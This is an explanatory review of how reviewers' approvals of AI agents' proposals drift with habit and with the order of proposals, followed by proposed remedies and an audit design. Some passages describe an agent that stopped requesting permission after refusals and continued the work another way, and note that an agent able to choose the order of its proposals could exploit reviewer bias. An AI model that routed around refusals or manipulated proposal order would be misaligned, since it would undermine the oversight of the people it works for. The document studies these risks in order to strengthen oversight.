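Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about their use of AI agents and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 48 percent said they read requests carefully, 34 percent said they skim them and 21 percent said they approve by default. About a third said they had become less careful over time.

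The interviewees gave several reasons. One had worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after seeing many similar requests. Another thought having to click every ten seconds defeated the purpose of a fast tool. A third often approved without much thought when rushing to finish something. Others trusted the agent more because it had done well before or was working in an isolated environment where it could do little damage.

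In the survey, 77 percent of respondents said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64 percent said the same of unexpected requests. The respondents were volunteers describing their own behaviour, and the results from Anthropic's testers suggest that people may be less careful than they think.

Records of code review show a similar trend. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) from AI agents. Approvals rose from 30.1 percent of reviews in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8 percent in the later half. Both figures are low because many reviews only add a comment. Among reviews that approved the code or requested changes, approvals rose from about 73 to 87 percent. Reviewers also wrote 22 percent fewer comments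 on specific lines in the last tenth of their reviews than in the first tenth.

Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation. Reviewers became more lenient as they gained experience, even after the researchers controlled for the date, and approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months. But the researchers did not measure the quality of the agents' code, and all four main agents received updates during the period, so reviewers may have correctly learned that the code needed less checking.

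This study is about how approval changes with experience. Approval rose from 28 percent in the first tenth of people's reviews to 42 percent in the last. A steady rise of that size would make a reviewer who isn't influenced by the previous decision appear to repeat it, but only by a little under one percentage point.

### The missing test

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have tested whether a person's decision on one AI proposal changes their decision on the next. The studies above measure habits that build up over dozens of decisions. A single decision could have a quite different effect, even in the opposite direction.

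*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) sets out a method for a related problem, dividing an algorithm's effect on a person's decision into an immediate effect and a habituation effect, which comes from earlier use of the algorithm. Habituation can change how often people yield to the algorithm, what happens when they do, or both.

Testing the effect of the previous decision would need a similar separation. A simple experiment would give many people the same borderline proposal at the same point in a session. For half of them, chosen at random, the proposal just before it would be plainly good, and for the other half plainly bad. The two proposals would have to come from unrelated tasks and different agents, so that the first gave no information about the second. Everyone would have seen the same number of prompts, so tiredness and habit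 could not explain a difference. Asking some people to predict the borderline proposal's quality before seeing it would help distinguish the gambler's fallacy from contrast.

### How agent queues differ from courts, banks and baseball

Without such a test, the best guide is a comparison between agent queues and the settings where researchers have measured the effect. The conclusions are inferences, and they don't all agree.

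An agent's requests often look alike and arrive seconds or minutes apart. Asylum judges and grant interviewers alternated most when the previous case was similar and recent, and loan officers who read quickly also alternated more. But all these people were judging each case. Someone who has stopped reading the prompts has no impression of the last command to compare with the next one, and will probably approve again. Speed and similarity should therefore increase alternation only while people are still paying attention.

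The high approval rate suggests a smaller effect. Asylum judges who granted or refused nearly everything barely alternated. A reviewer who approves 97 percent of all proposals can also approve at most 3 percentage points more often after a rejection. The effect could be much larger for plans, since users approve only 61 percent of them.

Asylum judges saw cases in a nearly random order and loan officers in a fully random one, whereas an AI agent sets the order of its proposals as it works through a task. This makes bias harder to measure, because risky steps may come in clumps, but it gives no reason to expect a bias towards alternating decisions rather than repeating them. If order influences reviewers, a system that can choose the order of its proposals could benefit from it.

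When a rejected plan is revised and resubmitted, an approval can follow the rejection without any bias, because revised plans are often better. The evidence is mixed on whether an earlier verdict biases people toward repeating it. Where there is evidence of a bias, an earlier rejection makes another rejection more likely.

In Claude Code's auto mode, when the second model blocks an action, the agent is given the reason and can try something else. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the tool asks the user to decide. The user's first decision may therefore come straight after a run of rejections by another reviewer. In the experiment with novice conference reviewers, participants gave a paper lower scores when they knew others had rejected it. Users may likewise be too strict after a run of blocks, although some extra suspicion would be justified.

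An agent may also stop asking for approval after a rejection, so the log would not show what the user might have decided next. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a user who had refused several of an agent's requests while debugging. The agent then stopped asking and continued the work another way.

Finally, a user often judges many proposals from a single agent, while an asylum judge or loan officer sees a different applicant each time. Baseball umpires are the closest match, because they judge a long series of pitches from the same pitcher. They still tended to alternate their calls, even though a true strike was slightly more likely after a called strike. But an umpire only judges where each pitch went, while the user of a new agent is also learning how far to trust it, which can be a good reason to repeat a decision.

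### When the last proposal should change the next decision

Suppose a reviewer expects nine out of ten proposals to be good but isn't sure how reliable this particular agent is. This belief can be described with a *Beta(9,1) distribution*, which treats the reviewer as having already seen nine good proposals and one bad one. Each new proposal adds one to the good or bad count. The reviewer should then put the chance that the next proposal is good at about 82 percent (nine out of 11) after a bad proposal, or about 91 percent (ten out of 11) after a good one.

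The gambler's fallacy has the opposite effect. A reviewer who thinks of proposals as balls drawn from an urn of nine good balls and one bad one will think, once the bad one has been drawn, that only good ones are left.

| Reviewer's belief | Chance the next proposal is good, after a good one | After a bad one |
|---|---|---|
| Certain that 90% of proposals are good and that they are independent | 90% | 90% |
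| Still learning about the agent, Beta(9,1) | 91% | 82% |
| Gambler's fallacy, urn of 10 | 89% | 100% |

A reviewer who is learning should therefore be stricter after a bad proposal, which makes the next borderline request more likely to be rejected. This isn't a bias, though it produces positive autocorrelation in a log of one agent's proposals. Alternation would be more suggestive of bias, provided the analyst has removed revised versions of rejected proposals. Learning and a tendency to alternate may also cancel out, so an autocorrelation near zero would not prove that reviewers judge each proposal on its merits.

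How much a reviewer should react to a bad proposal depends on how many of the agent's proposals they have already reviewed. If 900 of the first 999 were good, one more bad one should lower the reviewer's estimate of the share that are good by less than a tenth of a percentage point. A long-time user who becomes much stricter after a single rejection is overreacting, unless there are signs that something has changed. For example, the rejected proposal may show that the agent has misunderstood the task, which would be a reason to be more suspicious of its next few proposals.

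This kind of learning also requires knowing which proposals were bad. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) studies a setting where people find out after each decision whether it was correct, then update their trust in the AI. But someone who rejects a coding agent's command may never learn whether it would have done harm. If they treat a mistaken rejection as evidence against the agent, they will be more likely to make further mistaken rejections.

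### An illustration at 93 percent approval

In a hypothetical example, a reviewer approves 93 percent of independent proposals, and an approval makes approval of the next proposal 5 percentage points less likely. The reversal formula then gives 2 × 0.05 × 0.93 × 0.07, or about 0.65 percent, which is six or seven decisions in 1,000.

| Previous decision | Decisions | Rejections on merit | Rejections with the bias |
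|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 930 | 65.1 | 68.4 |
| Rejected | 70 | 4.9 | 1.6 |
| All | 1,000 | 70 | 70 |

Half of the reversals are approvals of proposals that the reviewer would otherwise have rejected. These make up only about three in 1,000 decisions, but they all come right after a rejection, where the reviewer misses two thirds of the proposals that deserved to be rejected. If an agent's bad proposals tend to come in clusters, more of them will follow a rejection than in this example, and the reviewer could miss more.

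How much these reversals matter depends on which proposals they affect. Three wrongly approved colour schemes would do little harm. But the reversals are likely to fall mostly on borderline cases, and an agent's request is often borderline because it could do some harm, like the request to delete the log folder. Wrongly approving one such request could do more harm than needlessly rejecting many.

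The assumed effect of 5 points is probably too large for a whole queue of permission prompts. It is close to the effect among grant interviewers, who said yes far less often and spent far longer on each case than people approving prompts do. If only one prompt in ten is borderline and the bias affects only those, it reverses fewer than one decision in 1,000.

At Claude Code's more recent approval rate of 97 percent, a 5-point effect is impossible because the approval rate after a rejection would have to be above 100 percent. The strongest possible alternation would reverse 0.18 percent of decisions. For plans, a 5-point effect would reverse about 2.4 percent.

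The direction of the bias is also uncertain. If reviewers were instead more likely to repeat their previous decision, by the same 5 points, the reversal rate would still be 0.65 percent, but the wrongful approvals would come after other approvals.

### Permission tools that learn from past approvals

If order affects approvals, some of its influence could outlast the decision, most simply when a user saves an answer that then applies to later cases. Anthropic reports that 62 percent of Claude Code users have either used the mode that bypasses permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

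A tool that learns from past decisions could have a similar effect without the user choosing a rule. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) built a tool that predicts whether a person will let an AI agent share a given piece of data. They asked about 200 people to make such decisions for an imaginary personal assistant. A language model then used some of each person's answers, along with predictions based on people who had answered similarly, to predict the rest.

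The predictions were right 85.1 percent of the time. Without any of the person's past decisions, they were right 66.9 percent of the time, and a history of one to four requests raised this by about 11 percentage points. A few answers can therefore have a large influence on what the tool does next.

For each past decision, the model received the request, the type of data, the tool requesting it and the person's answer. Wu and colleagues don't mention including the order of the decisions. Suppose someone who would otherwise share their travel dates refuses mainly because they have just approved two other doubtful requests. The history would record the refusal but not the reason for it, and the assistant might go on refusing similar requests for months.

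This is an inference, since Wu and colleagues didn't test for an effect of order. In a long history with varied orders, such errors should partly average out, because the same kind of request would sometimes follow an approval and sometimes a rejection. They would not average out if a tool gave every new user the same questions in the same order. Each question would then always follow the same earlier question, so many users' answers would contain the same error, and the tool would treat it as a shared preference.

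A high accuracy score would not reveal the problem either, because it measures how well the tool predicts people's answers, including their mistakes. In the study's favour, Wu and colleagues trained and tested the assistant only on answers of "always share" or "never share", and people may think harder about a permanent answer than about a single approval.

There is evidence that approvals can be a poor guide to what people want. Before Yan's simulated day, participants answered questions about similar actions. In the group that set rules, 56 prompts concerned an overreaching action that the person had earlier said the assistant should never take, and participants approved 24 of these prompts. Some may have had good reasons to change their minds after seeing the details, but a tool that learned only from the approvals would miss the earlier objections. Salerno and colleagues likewise warn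 that repeated approvals may reflect tiredness or deadlines and shouldn't by themselves count as a lasting preference.

An AI reviewer can also mistake approval of one action for consent to a later one in the same session. When Anthropic tested auto mode on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far, the reviewing model missed 17 percent. In most of the misses the company examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented, sometimes because a similar action had been approved earlier.

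Approvals can also influence the agent itself. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, warn that poor oversight can reinforce itself if developers treat approvals as a sign of success when training an agent. Their argument is about tired and inattentive overseers, and they do not test it experimentally. The same reasoning would apply to approvals that depended on the order of the proposals, since developers would be treating those as successes too.

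## Ways to reduce the effect, and how well each is supported

Most proposed remedies change the order of the cases, add reviewers, or correct decisions afterwards. Researchers have tried several on AI judges or in simulations, but few on people, and apparently none on people approving an AI agent's actions.

### Choosing the order of cases

Echterhoff, Yarmand and McAuley (2022), in *AI-Moderated Decision-Making*, describe a system that chooses each new case according to what the reviewer has just decided. It has three parts:

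- A classifier predicts the right answer for each case from its content alone, so the order can't affect it.
- A neural network with a running memory learns to predict the reviewer's next decision from the earlier ones and the classifier's predictions. The researchers treat the state of that memory as a measure of how strongly recent decisions are influencing the reviewer.
- A third program, trained by trial and error, picks the next case so as to keep that measure low.

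The researchers had records of 26,174 graduate admissions decisions by 117 reviewers, but they tested the system on crowd workers because they thought it would be unethical to experiment on real applicants. The workers read customers' product reviews and said whether each product interested them. With the system, their agreement with the "correct" answer was about 7 percentage points higher than with random order. A simple rule that alternated strong and weak items raised agreement by 3 points.

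These gains are hard to interpret. Workers' answers were judged against a customer's star rating, and a worker may reasonably have no interest in a book that somebody else loved. Alternating good and bad items could also raise agreement with the ratings without reducing bias. If a good item looks even better after a bad one, the worker is more likely to give the right answer, but this doesn't help with borderline items. The trained system may have worked in a similar way, but the researchers could not tell what strategy it had learned.

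Their measure of bias is also doubtful. It is the correlation between a decision and the number of decisions since the last approval, and it went from −0.22 in random order to −0.15 at best. A negative value means approvals become rarer as a run of rejections gets longer. Pooling strict reviewers with lenient ones would produce the same pattern without any bias.

For admissions, Echterhoff and colleagues corrected past decisions instead of changing the order. Their program was more likely to adjust a decision, using a classifier's answer, the longer the reviewer had gone without accepting anyone. Agreement with the admissions committee rose by about 2 points, but the measure of bias barely changed, from −0.25 to −0.24. The classifier had learned from the committee's decisions and was 98 percent accurate, so relying on it more would have raised agreement whether or not the adjusted decisions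 were biased.

Reordering would be difficult with a coding agent, which usually can't take its steps in a different order. Reordering is more realistic when one person reviews proposals from many independent agents, although some agents would have to wait longer for an answer. It also requires a classifier that can tell strong proposals from weak ones before the person sees them.

### Briefings, timetables and extra interviews

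Radbruch and Schiprowski considered four ways to reduce the influence of the previous candidate in interviews and evaluated one of them in practice. From January 2023, the study grant programme's briefing for evaluators explained the contrast effect, summarised the research findings and suggested ways to counteract it. Evaluators' tendency to alternate between yes and no did not detectably shrink.

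The researchers conclude that the briefing did not halve the effect. Their simplest before-and-after comparison supports this, but a second comparison that also uses earlier years is less precise, and its margin of error includes a reduction of up to 4.7 points, which would be most of the effect. A short briefing probably achieves little, but the evidence does not rule out a substantial benefit.

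The change to the timetable was only simulated. A program starts with a random candidate and repeatedly adds the one least similar to the last. If similarity affects evaluators as it did in the real interviews, this order would reduce the alternation by about 40 percent, or by about 20 percent if the program used only the candidates' gender. The change would cost very little, so it would be worth testing in real interviews.

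Adding interviews is a more expensive option. Each additional evaluator sees the candidate after a different person, so the errors gradually average out. But the simulation suggests that both organisations would need about ten interviews per candidate, instead of three, to halve the previous candidate's influence on final decisions.

An approach that takes less work is to flag only the votes that decided the outcome and came after an unusually strong or weak candidate. The committee could then discuss those candidates for longer or arrange another interview. A similar rule for AI proposals might call for a second opinion on a risky action that a person approved immediately after a rejection. Nobody appears to have tested either version.

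### Random order and a second reviewer

Randomising the order is fair in that every case is equally likely to get a bad position. But Wang and Pananjady (2022) point out in *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* that any one competition still takes place in one particular order.

Randomising the order of proposals spreads the bias evenly across them but does not remove it from any one decision. Suppose a borderline proposal has a 45 percent chance of approval after a plainly good proposal and a 55 percent chance after a plainly bad one. If it is equally likely to follow either, its chance before the order is drawn is 50 percent, the same as for every other borderline proposal. Once the order is fixed, its chance is either 45 or 55 percent.

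A second reviewer can cancel much of the remaining bias by working through the queue in the opposite order. If the queue holds a good proposal, a borderline one and a bad one, in that order, the first reviewer reaches the borderline proposal after the good one and the second reaches it after the bad one. The table applies when the borderline proposal needs both approvals and the reviewers decide independently. Without any bias, its chance of approval would be 25 percent.

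| What came just before the borderline proposal | First reviewer approves | Second reviewer approves | Both approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good proposal for both | 45% | 45% | 20.25% |
| Good for one, bad for the other | 45% | 55% | 24.75% |
| Bad proposal for both | 55% | 55% | 30.25% |

Two separate random orders would produce the middle row only half the time. Opposite orders always produce it in this queue, but not when the borderline proposal is between two good ones, because both reviewers would then reach it after a good one. Each reviewer's vote is still as biased as before, and adding a second reviewer doubles the work.

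### Correcting scores afterwards

Wang and Pananjady propose a statistical correction for scores. They assume that a reviewer with no prior knowledge judges each item by its rank among the items seen so far. If the item in position *t* has rank *r*, counting from the worst, its score is

*r*/(*t* + 1) + random error

The first item always scores about one half, because there is nothing to compare it with. This can put items in the wrong order even without random error, as in this sequence of five:

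| Position | True rank (5 is best) | Rank so far | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 of 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 of 2 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 of 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 of 4 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 of 5 | 0.33 |

The last item is better than the first but gets a lower score. To correct this, the method finds the rank that best explains each score. A score of 0.33 in fifth position fits an item that is second from the bottom, so the method inserts the item there. Doing this for every item recovers the true ranking.

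The researchers showed 50 people circles in this order and asked how large each was compared with the whole set. Only 10 rated the last circle above the first. When the first and last circles swapped places, 49 of 50 people in another group ranked the two correctly.

The correction improved the rankings in this experiment. In another, with ten circles, it helped only when the researchers assumed that people had started with experience equivalent to having seen five or ten items. In a third experiment, which used all 120 possible orders of five circles, the raw scores did well and the method overcorrected. The third is the most relevant to an ordinary queue, because the researchers chose the orders in the other two to bring out the bias.

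Wang and Pananjady therefore advise using the method alongside the raw scores and looking more closely at any case where the two disagree. The method is less suited to approvals because it needs scores on a scale, and a yes or no gives little information about rank. It also gives all earlier items equal weight, so it works better for a reviewer who is still learning the range of quality than for one who reacts mainly to the last case.

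### Fixes for AI judges

The most direct fix for an AI judge is to start a new conversation for each item, as Temkit recommends. The drawback is that the model must read the instructions again each time. If the instructions take 2,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) and each of 30 proposals takes 200, separate conversations use 66,000 tokens of input, compared with 8,000 for a single batch.

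Separate conversations also prevent useful comparison. Li and Ding note that judging items together lets the judge measure each one against the standard set by the rest, as a grant panel may want. A model reviewing an agent's actions might need the user's instructions and some of the session's history, which a developer could provide without including the model's earlier verdicts.

For developers who must use batches, Temkit suggests mixing items likely to get a yes with items likely to get a no. This option is weaker because balanced histories also changed the models' answers in Temkit's experiment.

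A *Williams design* is a more systematic way to balance a set of batches. Each item appears equally often in every position and comes immediately after every other item equally often. For four items, these four orders are enough:

- A, B, D, C
- B, C, A, D
- C, D, B, A
- D, A, C, B

Li and Ding tested the design in simulations where a judge had to find the best of six items. Compared with random orders, Williams orders raised the success rate by 1.2 to 3.1 percentage points for a simulated judge based on Claude Haiku 4.5, but made no detectable difference for one based on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The design requires no extra judgments from anyone who already plans enough batches, but 30 items need at least 30 batches, and the benefit shrinks as the number of items grows.

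Even with balanced orders, two groups of items can have the same average log odds of acceptance but different average acceptance rates. Suppose both items in group B have log odds of −1 (a 27 percent chance of acceptance), while group A has one item at −3 (5 percent) and one at +1 (73 percent). The average log odds are −1 in both groups, but the average acceptance rate is 39 percent in group A and 27 percent in group B.

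Li and Ding define a group's quality as its average log odds, so they count any difference found between two groups with the same average as a false positive. In their simulations, comparing simple averages produced false positives 18 percent of the time with 30 batches and 55 percent with 150, because more data narrowed the margin of error around a wrong estimate. Estimating each item's quality with their statistical model of the judge, which also accounts for earlier verdicts, kept the rate at about 4 to 6 percent with the standard test. The simulated judges followed that same model, so the method might work less well with real judges.

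Simple averaging can be a mistake for some questions, but comparing acceptance rates is the right way to find out which group the judge accepts more often. The discrepancy would exist even if earlier verdicts had no influence, so the model-based estimate is only partly a remedy for sequential bias.

The last fix is for systems that show a model past cases and their recorded decisions. Yao and colleagues had a second model decide each past case again from its facts, then showed the new decision instead of the stored one. When they reversed a quarter of the stored decisions at random, the errors moved DeepSeek's decisions by an average of 15.7 percentage points toward the wrong records. The researchers aimed to cut this effect by at least 70 percent. The four versions of the fix they tried cut it by an estimated 31 to 50 percent, and the margin of error for each included no improvement.

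An unplanned analysis was more favourable. It counted only changes in the direction of the reversed records, and by that measure the second model removed most of the influence. Hiding the recorded decisions worked about as well when the errors were random, but less well when they were concentrated in the cases the system was most likely to retrieve.

Having a second model decide the cases again also introduces that model's own mistakes. Even with a correct archive, the second model changed 22 to 30 percent of DeepSeek's decisions, while rerunning DeepSeek changed 15 percent. In a permission tool that learns from past approvals, order would probably affect far fewer than a quarter of the records, so using a second model to catch decisions that depended on order could easily add more errors than it removed.

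### Pauses, variety, information and pay

The evidence for several simpler measures is mostly indirect. Longer gaps were associated with less alternation in the grant interviews, and a 24-minute break weakened the gambler's fallacy in a coin-flip experiment. Nobody has tested whether adding breaks to a review queue would help. Waiting half an hour between permission prompts would make a coding agent nearly useless, but a short pause before irreversible actions might be practical.

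Mixing unlike cases has similar support, since asylum judges and grant evaluators alternated between yes and no most when consecutive cases were alike. However, when people switched between rating faces and ringtones, their ratings still moved towards the previous one. Mixing cases may therefore reduce contrast without reducing anchoring. It could also slow reviewers down by making them switch between unrelated tasks.

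Clearer information should help, because umpires' previous calls had almost no effect on how they called obvious pitches. A tool could show which files a command would delete and whether a backup exists, so that fewer proposals are borderline. This is a reasonable inference, but the umpire data compare easy pitches with hard ones and don't show whether making a hard case easier reduces the bias.

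*BiasEye* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2024) tested, in a small experiment, a tool that gives reviewers more information about the whole set of cases. Twenty participants scored 40 applications to a master's programme. Half of the participants had a panel showing how each applicant compared with the rest. Everyone then used a summary page, where a model trained on their own scores flagged possible inconsistencies.

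People with the panel revised their scores more often at first and less often later, and they agreed more closely about the strongest applicants. But the researchers had no correct scores for comparison and did not measure the influence of the previous applicant. When choosing examples to train the model, 13 of 19 participants left out the first five to ten applicants because they thought they had judged them too strictly or too leniently. This suggests that letting reviewers revisit their earliest decisions could help, though too late for actions an agent had already carried out.

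Paying for accuracy is the best supported of these measures, because the experimenters randomly assigned loan officers to pay schemes. But the estimates were imprecise, and the flat scheme itself gave officers an incentive to approve loans. Paying people for accurate reviews of AI proposals would require knowing which decisions were right, which is hardest in borderline cases. An employer could include test proposals with known answers, but these would mostly be clear cases.

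### Auditing an approval queue

Before paying for any remedy, an organisation could check whether order affects its own reviewers. Showing old proposals to a second person and counting disagreements is not enough, because two people often disagree for other reasons. The audit also needs to control what comes just before each proposal:

1. Take a sample of proposals from the log and ask several people to rate them without seeing the original verdicts. Keep the proposals that divide opinion, and leave out any that make sense only as part of a longer sequence.
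2. Save the information that the original reviewer had, but hide the verdict.
3. Give each proposal to two new reviewers. Choose one of them at random to see it just after a plainly good proposal from an unrelated task, and show it to the other just after a plainly bad one.
4. Give every reviewer equal numbers of both arrangements, and add some ordinary proposals so that the pattern is hard to notice.
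5. Compare the approval rate after good proposals with the rate after bad ones. A lower rate after good ones indicates alternation, and a higher rate indicates repetition.
6. Compare the new verdicts with the original ones. If the original reviewers were stricter than the new ones mainly after an approval, order probably affected the live queue as well.

The audit needs about 1,570 borderline proposals, each judged twice (3,140 verdicts), to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 5-point difference at the usual significance level. This assumes that the approval rate is near 50 percent and that the two verdicts on a proposal differ about half the time, as they would if each verdict were a coin toss. If they differ only 30 percent of the time, about 940 proposals are enough. A reviewer who judges 30 borderline proposals in a session must also judge 30 good or bad ones that precede them. At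 30 borderline verdicts per session, collecting all 3,140 would take about 105 sessions. A small team could look for a 15-point difference with about 350 verdicts.

Using only the original log would take far longer. If 93 percent of proposals are approved and one in ten is borderline, collecting 1,570 borderline decisions that came straight after a rejection would require more than 220,000 decisions in total.

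Reviewers who know that no agent will act on their audit answers may be less careful than usual, so they should at least work at their normal speed and use the same screen as in the live queue.

Testing a remedy takes many more verdicts than detecting the bias. An organisation would need about 50,000 verdicts, some made after a pause and some without one, to find out whether pausing halves a 5-point effect. Few organisations could ask people for that many, but an AI judge could produce them automatically, so remedies are much easier to test on AI judges.
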